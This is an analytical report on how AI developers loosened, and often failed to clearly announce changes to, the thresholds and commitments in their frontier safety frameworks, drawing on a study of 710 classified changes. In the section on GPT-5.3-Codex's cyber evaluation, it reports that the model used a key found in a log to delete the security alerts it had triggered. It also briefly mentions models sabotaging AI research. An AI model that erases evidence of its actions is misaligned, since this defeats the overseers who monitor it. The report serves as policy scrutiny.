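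The factor of two was only an example, so it never strictly bound Google DeepMind, but it gave outsiders a figure they could use to challenge the company. If progress had reached 2.3x and the company had denied that this was substantial, it would have had to explain why its own example no longer applied. Under the newer wording, it could call 2.3x insubstantial without contradicting the definition.

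The dates also mattered. Suppose progress ran at a steady pace from 2020 to 2024 and then became 50 percent faster each year. By 2026 it would be 2.25 times the old pace, and by 2028 about five times. If the company compared each year with the one before, it would never find more than a 1.5x acceleration. "Historical rates" need not mean the previous year, but the company can choose the period.

Dropping "can" changed the test from what a model could do to what it had already done. This has advantages, because a company can measure an acceleration that has happened but must partly guess what a model could achieve. A powerful model also won't speed up research if nobody uses it for research.

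But the safeguards also have to protect against thieves, who could use stolen weights to accelerate their own research whether or not Google DeepMind had done so. The company may also need time to build better security, and a threshold based on realised effects gives it no warning, because research has already sped up when the threshold is met. Anthropic's threshold is better in this respect, since it covers a doubling that the company expects.

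Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. That is hard to reconcile with the text, because replacing "2x from 2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates" removed the number and the dates, making the definition less sharp and the threshold harder to check. Dropping "can" also made the threshold harder to reach. The company said it continued to apply safeguards before models reached the thresholds, which partly answers the worry about timing.

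Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced a new category, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the company also merged its AI research domain with the one for misaligned models. The merger is logical because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to sabotage it. The commentary is favourable overall but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Neither change defines "substantially" with a number.

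### OpenAI's distant upper threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, uses both kinds of test. A model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, which has two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

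The lagging indicator has the fixed baseline that Google DeepMind gave up, so it is easier to check. But it requires a fivefold acceleration, far more than the doubling Anthropic uses, and the acceleration must last "several months". If that means four months, OpenAI would make as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace before the indicator was met. The leading indicator could be met earlier, but OpenAI would have to decide what counts as outperforming a research scientist.

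High is the more important level for a company that wants early warning, but it has no numerical threshold. Someone has to estimate how much a human assistant would help each researcher, then compare AI's effect with that estimate. A finding that AI raises researchers' output by 30 percent would fall short of High if the assistant's help were estimated at 40 percent, but would be enough if it were estimated at 25 percent. A gain close to the fourfold one that Anthropic's staff reported in March would exceed High on almost any estimate, unless OpenAI discounted it heavily.

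In September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated research intern". The High threshold depends on the total effect on OpenAI's researchers, so many fast, cheap interns could help as much as one experienced engineer, even though "intern" sounds more junior. The framework has no level called "intern", so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement alone whether the company had reached High. OpenAI's declaration about Astra that month concerned hacking, which it assesses separately. METR had judged in June that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement, but that is little evidence about High or about later models.

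OpenAI had already said in August that it would revise the framework. If it changes the self-improvement thresholds, it will do so just as its models take on more of its research. If OpenAI published how its latest models scored under both the old and new wording, outsiders could see whether the revision changed the result.

### Thresholds outside AI research

Developers have redefined other thresholds in similar ways. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers damage comparable to COVID-19, which lowers the threshold, but it also requires that the model be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which raises it. On its policy page, Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern",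 and it used the same words for the AI research revision in July. That may be true of both revisions, but it doesn't show whether either threshold was raised or lowered.

xAI, the developer of Grok, dropped a numerical limit altogether. In December 2025 its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. By June 2026, Zhu found, xAI had replaced this with a general promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Zhu found no published explanation for the change.

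The old limit was a poor safeguard, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the tests would have passed. It also measured only one kind of bad behaviour, while the new criterion covers every risk that xAI identifies. But an outsider with access to the model could have run MASK to check whether xAI had broken its rule. If xAI now calls a risk acceptable, an outsider can disagree but has no published figure to test that judgement against. xAI could have kept the MASK limit, or made it stricter, alongside the broader criterion.

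## How promised responses were loosened and how much of it was announced

A developer can weaken a trigger without changing its threshold by changing what it promises to do when a model reaches that threshold. The invented laboratory could keep its tests and its definition of "doubled", but replace "we will move 30 percent of our researchers to safety work" with "we will aim to move up to 30 percent, taking account of what our rivals do". It could then declare the threshold met and move nobody without breaking its promise.

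Several developers have loosened their promised responses since 2023. They announced some of the largest changes and explained them at length, but a reader can find many of the smaller ones only by comparing two long documents.

### From pausing to delaying under conditions

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, promised in bold type that the company would pause scaling (work to make its models more capable) or delay releasing new models whenever scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for the level of danger involved. Anthropic expected some of its commitments to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the pause promise as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

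In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic wrote that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures in the meantime, provided these gave the same level of assurance. Suppose a model needed a secure computing cluster that would take six months to build. Under the first version, Anthropic would have had to stop scaling until the cluster was ready. Under version 2.0, its executives could restrict the model to a few dozen employees, judge that this protected the weights equally well, and go on using it.

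At that point, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Zhu quotes a more specific promise from Version 2.2, the May 2025 revision that also narrowed a security standard. Anthropic would monitor each new model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and would pause if the model became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.

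Zhu classes the change from version 1.0 to 2.0 of Anthropic's policy as a silent weakening, because the changelog doesn't mention that the company no longer had to stop scaling whenever its safeguards fell behind. The changelog begins by saying that Anthropic was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could defend that sentence, since the general commitment was still in the policy. But Zhu's classification seems fair, because someone who read only the changelog would not have learned that the requirement to stop had been dropped.

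Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the remaining unconditional pause with commitments that depend on what Anthropic's competitors are doing. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that meets Anthropic's AI research threshold. The last row is an inference from the absence of any commitment that covers that case.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
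| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
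| A close competitor has weak protections, or the evidence about competitors is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last situation may well be the most common. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. The second row also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of competitors grows, because one careless company would be enough to release Anthropic from the commitment to delay. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and was 80 percent sure that each could make a strong argument for safety, it would be only about 41 percent sure that all four could (0.8^4, assuming the four cases are independent).

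The promise in the first row also has a built-in time limit. If Anthropic stopped work with a six-month lead and its nearest rival continued at the same pace, the lead would last about six months. If the missing safeguards took a year to build, Anthropic could resume work halfway through that year without breaking its promise.

Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, the company began with a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors lacked similar protection. Under the new one, it begins with a lower level and raises it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections, and it promised to maintain the ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals did. But they say it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even those unconditional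 commitments.

### What competitor clauses allow

From the beginning, Anthropic's policy had a competitor clause that let the company relax its promise to pause because of what other developers did, but the clause was narrow at first. Williams and Freund trace it to a provision for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with defence. Elsewhere in version 1.0, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk when it judged how much danger a model added. It explained that counting them could lead to a "race to the bottom", and that another company's dangerous model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

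The second version of the policy had a broader clause, which thezvi quotes. It allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements only if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. As thezvi reads version 3.0, Anthropic is now willing to pass a threshold first unless its rivals have explicitly committed to hold back.

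In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. Zhu notes that OpenAI disclosed the change in its changelog. When OpenAI introduced the clause, it said that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision to its framework that allows it to consider its models' marginal risk when deciding whether to deploy them. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

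Each clause is reasonable for a developer acting alone, since its safeguards prevent less harm when a rival's model has none. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when several developers measure their risk against one another, they could collectively weaken their standards.

In an invented example, one careless developer creates 10 units of risk a year and three careful developers create 1 unit each, for a total of 13. Each careful developer's policy lets it relax its safeguards if this raises the total by no more than 10 percent, which it considers small. The three take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each measures the increase against the total at the time.

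| After | Total risk | Careless developer | Three careful developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation | 13.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| One round | 17.3 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Two rounds | 23.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Three rounds | 30.7 | 10.0 | 20.7 |

After three rounds, the careful developers create twice as much risk as the careless one, although none of them took a step that its own policy treated as large. The risk keeps growing because each developer counts the others' relaxations as existing risk, which raises its baseline. If each could make only one addition, of at most 10 percent of the original 13 units, the total would stop at 16.9. Anthropic's rule in version 1.0 would have prevented any such growth because it left competitors' models out of the baseline.

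The real clauses have more restrictions than the invented one. Anthropic's old clause applied only if the competitor posed a serious risk to the world. A developer that has to announce each adjustment will also probably face criticism each time. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival sets a minimum, but that minimum falls whenever the least careful rival gets worse. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and Anthropic also needs approval from its board and trust when it relies heavily on competitors' risk. These procedures would make a collective decline easier to see, but they don't limit how far it could go.

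### Meta's announced change and its unannounced ones

In April 2026, Meta changed its framework's response to a model that reaches the "high" risk level from "Do not release" in version 1.1 to "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2. Its changelog quoted both phrases, so readers could see the change without opening the old version.

The change was smaller than the two labels suggest. Under the old framework, Meta was already supposed to work on reducing a high-risk model to a moderate level. Under the new one, it will still not deploy such a model externally unless it has strong additional evidence that its safeguards withstand deliberate attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Zhu therefore recorded the change as a weakening with some strengthening. The main loss is that Meta's default has changed from not deploying such a model to deploying it under certain conditions, and Meta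 itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough.

Meta had been less open a year earlier, in March 2025, when it replaced the file for version 1.1 with different text but kept the version number. The new text covered only models that exceeded the most capable ones available, and no longer those that matched them. Meta also replaced "catastrophic outcome" with "threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model.

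### How Zhu counted the changes

Critics naturally collect the worst examples, so these episodes don't show how common unannounced changes are. Zhu's study, published in September 2026, tried to count every change in a large set of revisions by all twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Zhu collected each developer's own account of each revision, nine related documents, and 43 versions of the frameworks, including nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label.

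Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced commitments through 12 of these pairs. The other seven pairs included all five for which Anthropic had published a redline. Zhu left those five out of the main count because a redline marks every change in the new text.

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that bound the developer to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu then compared the older and newer texts and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added each commitment. A relocated commitment survived only in a separate document or among non-binding recommendations. The comparison produced 710 entries. Zhu treated a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly they were bound, what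 they had to disclose or what would happen as a result. New wording with the same force did not count.

Zhu then classified each material change by what a person would learn from reading only the developer's account of the revision. A change was "announced" if that person would know which commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It was "silent" if the account did not identify the change at all.

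Microsoft only partly announced a change to its framework. It had promised to discuss every six months how the framework might need to improve, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the schedule had changed, but not that Microsoft had halved the minimum frequency.

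Zhu calculated two rates to deal with such cases. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0, for example, it made 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partially announced and 27 silent:

strict rate = (27 + 31) / 86 ≈ 67%

lenient rate = 27 / 86 ≈ 31%

The eight pairs for which the developer published an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 59 to 69) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 percent; 26 to 35) on the lenient reading.

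| Revision | Form of the developer's account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Weakened, removed or relocated (new commitments excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
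| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | No rate | No rate | 65% |

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the study gives it no silent rate. This means that a developer that explains nothing doesn't worsen the overall figure. If xAI's 88 changes were added as silent ones, the strict rate would rise to about 71 percent and the lenient rate to about 43 percent.

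Some of the unannounced changes affected outside checks. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI said it would continue to enable external research and government access for model releases. Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the difference. The changelog also did not mention the footnote under which models derived from a weaker one ordinarily need no additional safeguards. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger protection, and its announcement did not identify the change.

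Longer explanations did not make the changes much easier to find. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet two-thirds of the changes were still silent on the strict reading. The share of silent changes on that reading tended to be lower when the developer listed more separate items, although eight pairs are too few to measure this well. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, and OpenAI listed twelve for 42.

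Zhu found that Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, the two prose summaries alone would have left two of the five unannounced. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter, and Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu suggests that regulators require developers to list each material change and its direction.

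### Whether developers hide weakenings more often

Excluding new commitments, Zhu counted 306 material changes across the twelve pairs, and 230 of them, or 75 percent, weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The result did not depend on one company, since the share stayed between 67 and 78 percent when any single developer was left out.

The 75 percent figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it doesn't measure how much weaker the frameworks became as a whole. If additions are included, weakened, removed or relocated commitments make up about 48 percent of all material changes. An added commitment doesn't always improve safety, since it can be as mild as "we may consider". The count also gives the loss of a promise to pause the same weight as a longer interval between meetings.

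Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings, but only on the strict reading.

| Type of change | Number | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |

On the lenient reading, which counts only changes that developers left out of their accounts entirely, the rates are 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. The strict reading also counts changes that developers mentioned without making the direction clear, and it gives rates of 70 and 52 percent. Developers were less likely to make the direction clear when they mentioned a weakening than when they mentioned a strengthening. By a standard test, a gap at least as large as the one between the strict rates would arise by chance about one time in 45.

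Even the strict result is less certain than the test suggests, because the test treats every change as independent, while changes in the same revision share authors and a changelog. A cruder check is to count revisions instead of individual changes. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7 percent of the time. In Anthropic's move to version 3.0, the gap was only two percentage points, and there were only four strengthenings to compare against. The pattern is suggestive, but a few more revisions could change it.

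Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The first is structural secrecy, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Specialists each see their own part of an organisation, and nobody sees how many small departures from the rules have accumulated. People writing a changelog would then describe the changes they had intended and miss others, but would have no reason to miss weakenings in particular. The second is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. In that case, unfavourable changes should be harder to see than other changes.

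Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling better, but doesn't infer that anyone hid the weakenings deliberately. The staff who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they designed, a form of motivated judgement that could produce the same vague descriptions as deliberate concealment. The equal rates on the lenient reading are a reason not to assume concealment, since a company trying to hide a weakening would do better to leave it out of the changelog.

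### How reliable the count is

Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the rules for classifying changes, made the final decisions and had a hypothesis about the result. No other person classified the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction.

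Zhu reran the classification three times, again with Claude, and re-examined the 249 entries on which any rerun disagreed. The strict rate barely changed, falling from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The lenient rate is a weak basis for strong claims because it changed so much when the same author applied the rules again. The finding that developers don't clearly announce most material changes is more reliable than any estimate of how many they don't mention at all.

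Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 entries. They closely matched Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes, but agreement on whether a change had been announced was below the level normally required for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. Among the sampled changes, the two models' strict rates were 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58 percent, so other coders would probably lower the headline figure somewhat but not reverse it.

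All these coders were versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots, and the policies they judged included that of their own developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's results are near the middle of the range, which shows no obvious favouritism but doesn't rule it out. Zhu has published the documents and the reasons for each decision, so another researcher could check them by hand.

The rates also depend on whether changes are counted by commitment or by section, because a developer that rewrites one section may change ten commitments and describe them all in one sentence. When Zhu counted by section, and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. These lower figures are more useful to somebody who wants to know which parts of a framework to reread, while the higher ones matter more to somebody who relies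 on a particular promise.

### What other reviewers found

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared versions of two developers' frameworks, including Google DeepMind's. They found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They also pointed out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

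They mainly scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A developer hardly needs to revise a promise this vague, because it can decline to pause without breaking the promise. Counting revisions will therefore miss promises that were weak from the start.

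The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs AI Policy Watchtower, which records edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce. According to Zhu, it documents individual changes but does not calculate a rate or test whether weakenings are harder to see. Its advantage is that it checks policies continuously, since somebody who compares only numbered versions can miss a replacement like Meta's, which kept the same label.

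A panel of seven outside reviewers was harsher in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger levels. It called this "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

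The reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and five of the companies answered a survey. Axios notes that several panel members are prominent advocates with serious worries about advanced AI. They may have been quicker than other readers to see a revision as a retreat, but anyone can check the main changes at Anthropic and Meta in the companies' own documents. The same index moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. A company can improve its overall record while weakening its promise to stop, and Meta's many new commitments in April may have helped it rise in the index.

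The researchers all relied heavily on the same public documents, and Zhu used some of SaferAI's examples to decide how to classify changes, so their findings support one another less than independent findings would. Together, the findings make a good case that several leading developers have weakened their written promises, but they contain little evidence about whether the companies' actual precautions also became weaker.

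### The case for revising a promise

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had three options once it no longer expected to keep its pause promise. It could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause to go ahead anyway, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to make commitments a company won't follow.

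They disliked the revision at first, mainly because of its change to the pause commitment, but became more favourable after studying the new risk reports and safety roadmap. They valued the coverage of models used only inside the company and the explanations of why Anthropic goes ahead despite the risks. They also gave the old promise less weight than some critics did, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

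Even some harsh critics accept part of this argument. thezvi thinks Anthropic broke its promises but thanks it for saying so in advance, and considers this much better than quietly changing the policy just before releasing a model. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. He argues that the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can verify more of them.

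Anthropic's revisions may each have been honest and even correct, but repeated revisions give people good reason to discount its next assurance. Ruben Bloom, a critic quoted by thezvi, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He says the company later abandoned that position and the scaling policy became the reason to trust it, until Anthropic loosened that too. Habryka also objects to the idea that Anthropic is working out which firm commitments are most useful. He says a company can't find this out by experimenting, because a commitment it is only trying out is not firm.

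Williams and Freund have reservations about dropping the promise. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the old promise made such a release more damaging to its reputation. A pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act, and they doubt that a published report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

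Honesty can justify loosening a promise only if the developer admits the change. This argument applies well to Anthropic's removal of the pause promise and to Meta's new response, because each company announced its change. It does not justify OpenAI's silence about its external access commitment, because OpenAI could have revised the commitment and added a line to its changelog.

A developer can admit that one promise is unworkable without giving up firm commitments in general. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as requiring the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also suggest setting minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals in its roadmap. Such a minimum would cost far less than a pause, and outsiders could hold the company to a specific figure.

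## What developers did when a threshold was reached or a promise fell due

A company's written promise is tested only when it becomes hard to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic have faced at least five such tests since 2023. One involved a promise of computing power. In the other four, a new model had reached a capability threshold or come so close that the company couldn't rule out that it had.

### OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power

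In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years. The pledge resembles the invented laboratory's promise of 30 percent, except that it didn't depend on a threshold.

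It was unclear whether "secured" covered only the chips OpenAI was already using or also the ones it had ordered, and "over four years" didn't specify how much the team would get in any one year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled that every year, it would have a total of 1,500 units over four years.

| Reading of the promise | First year | Fourth year | Share of the four-year total |
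|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 level, every year | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| 20% of one year's supply at the 2023 level, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, all in the fourth year | 0 | 20 | 1.3% |

The words "to date" rule out the reading in the first row, although many people probably understood the promise that way. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team nothing for three years without breaking the promise.

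Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI also told US senators that it had never meant the promise for only one team. That claim is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligent AI and described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making its products safe.

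The broader reading makes the promise much easier to keep. The company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. If that work took half of the company's computing power, monitoring would use about another tenth. That would meet half of the pledge without any alignment research.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that show whether it is keeping either version of the promise. The four years run until July 2027, so it can still say the promise isn't due yet. But the team it made the promise for no longer exists, and OpenAI changed who would benefit only after people complained that it hadn't delivered. It didn't have to amend a policy to make that change, because the promise was only a sentence in an announcement.

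### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need the ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, and put the burden of proof on the company.

In one of Anthropic's trials of its next model, Claude Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. On May 22, 2025, it declared as a precaution that the threshold's safeguards applied, and released Opus 4 with them in place.

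Meeting the standard took substantial work. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. It also filtered conversations. A research version of those filters from earlier that year had increased the computation needed to answer by about 24 percent, a considerable burden for a commercial service.

But eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on May 14, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights", whom Anthropic called sophisticated insiders.

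Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, objected that safety policies are not supposed to work this way. Anthropic called the change minor, but he pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access, and it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that the company could keep out criminal gangs, which the standard still covered, if it did not protect against insiders, because hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access. He worried that staff would find it harder to judge the company's security, since one of their easiest checks is to ask themselves how they would steal the weights.

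Anthropic's reasons concerned the dangers ASL-3 security was meant to address. It argued that stolen weights account for little of the risk that amateurs will make biological weapons, and that the risks from a model able to replace a junior researcher don't depend on theft. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the first argument but rejected the second, because a rival with weaker safeguards could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. He also argued that ASL-3 security had to be adequate until models reached the next threshold, by which time they would be far more valuable to thieves.

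Anthropic's argument about amateurs is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. The timing suggests that the company either did not meet the old standard or could not show that it did, since a company that already complied would have had little reason to hurry. The trigger did lead Anthropic to build expensive protections that it had promised two years before. But when one part of the standard blocked a launch, Anthropic changed that part rather than delay the launch.

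### OpenAI's High declaration in biology

OpenAI made its first precautionary High declaration in biology on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. A month earlier, it had announced that its models were approaching the threshold and outlined the safeguards it was preparing.

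The evidence was still mixed seven months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that all the models it compared beat the median expert's score of 22.1 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, but all fell short of the median expert's 42 percent on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it compares results with its thresholds, so that they don't make a model look less capable than it is. It has kept treating models in the GPT-5 series as High and applying the same safeguards, although neither result proves that a novice could make a weapon.

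The declaration did not prevent a release, partly because OpenAI had changed its framework three months before. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. To account for safeguards, it would retest the model with them in place and apply the rule to the new score. In version 2, OpenAI dropped this method, which it called "flawed", and had its Safety Advisory Group judge a written report on the safeguards instead.

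OpenAI had a good reason for this change. A protected model may refuse every question in a test and still help an attacker who phrases a request differently, so a second test could make weak safeguards look strong. But the old method required a score below a fixed level, while under the new one OpenAI judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, praised the types of safeguards the framework described but found it very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough. OpenAI therefore made its first High declaration soon after gaining more freedom to decide that its response was adequate.

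### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again did this without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, which covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice.

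OpenAI had pass marks for three sets of tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach all of them.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Same level | Same level |
| Attacks on flawed web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI had not treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High, because the model was not consistent enough. The web application test is meant to measure consistency, but the new model's score there differs from GPT-5.2-Codex's by only about three of 102 runs. Their results differ more clearly on the network attacks. In one of these, the new model found a key in a system log and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off.

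OpenAI warned that even excellent results on all three tests would not prove that a model could attack hardened targets. An outside firm, Irregular, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI could have used these doubts to avoid a declaration, and it deserves credit for not doing so.

The company had also been preparing for a High declaration. In December 2025, Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that it was assuming new models could pose a High risk. When the declaration came, the safeguards against misuse were ready and placed few demands on customers. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced hacking abilities by default, subject to monitoring. Those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep them.

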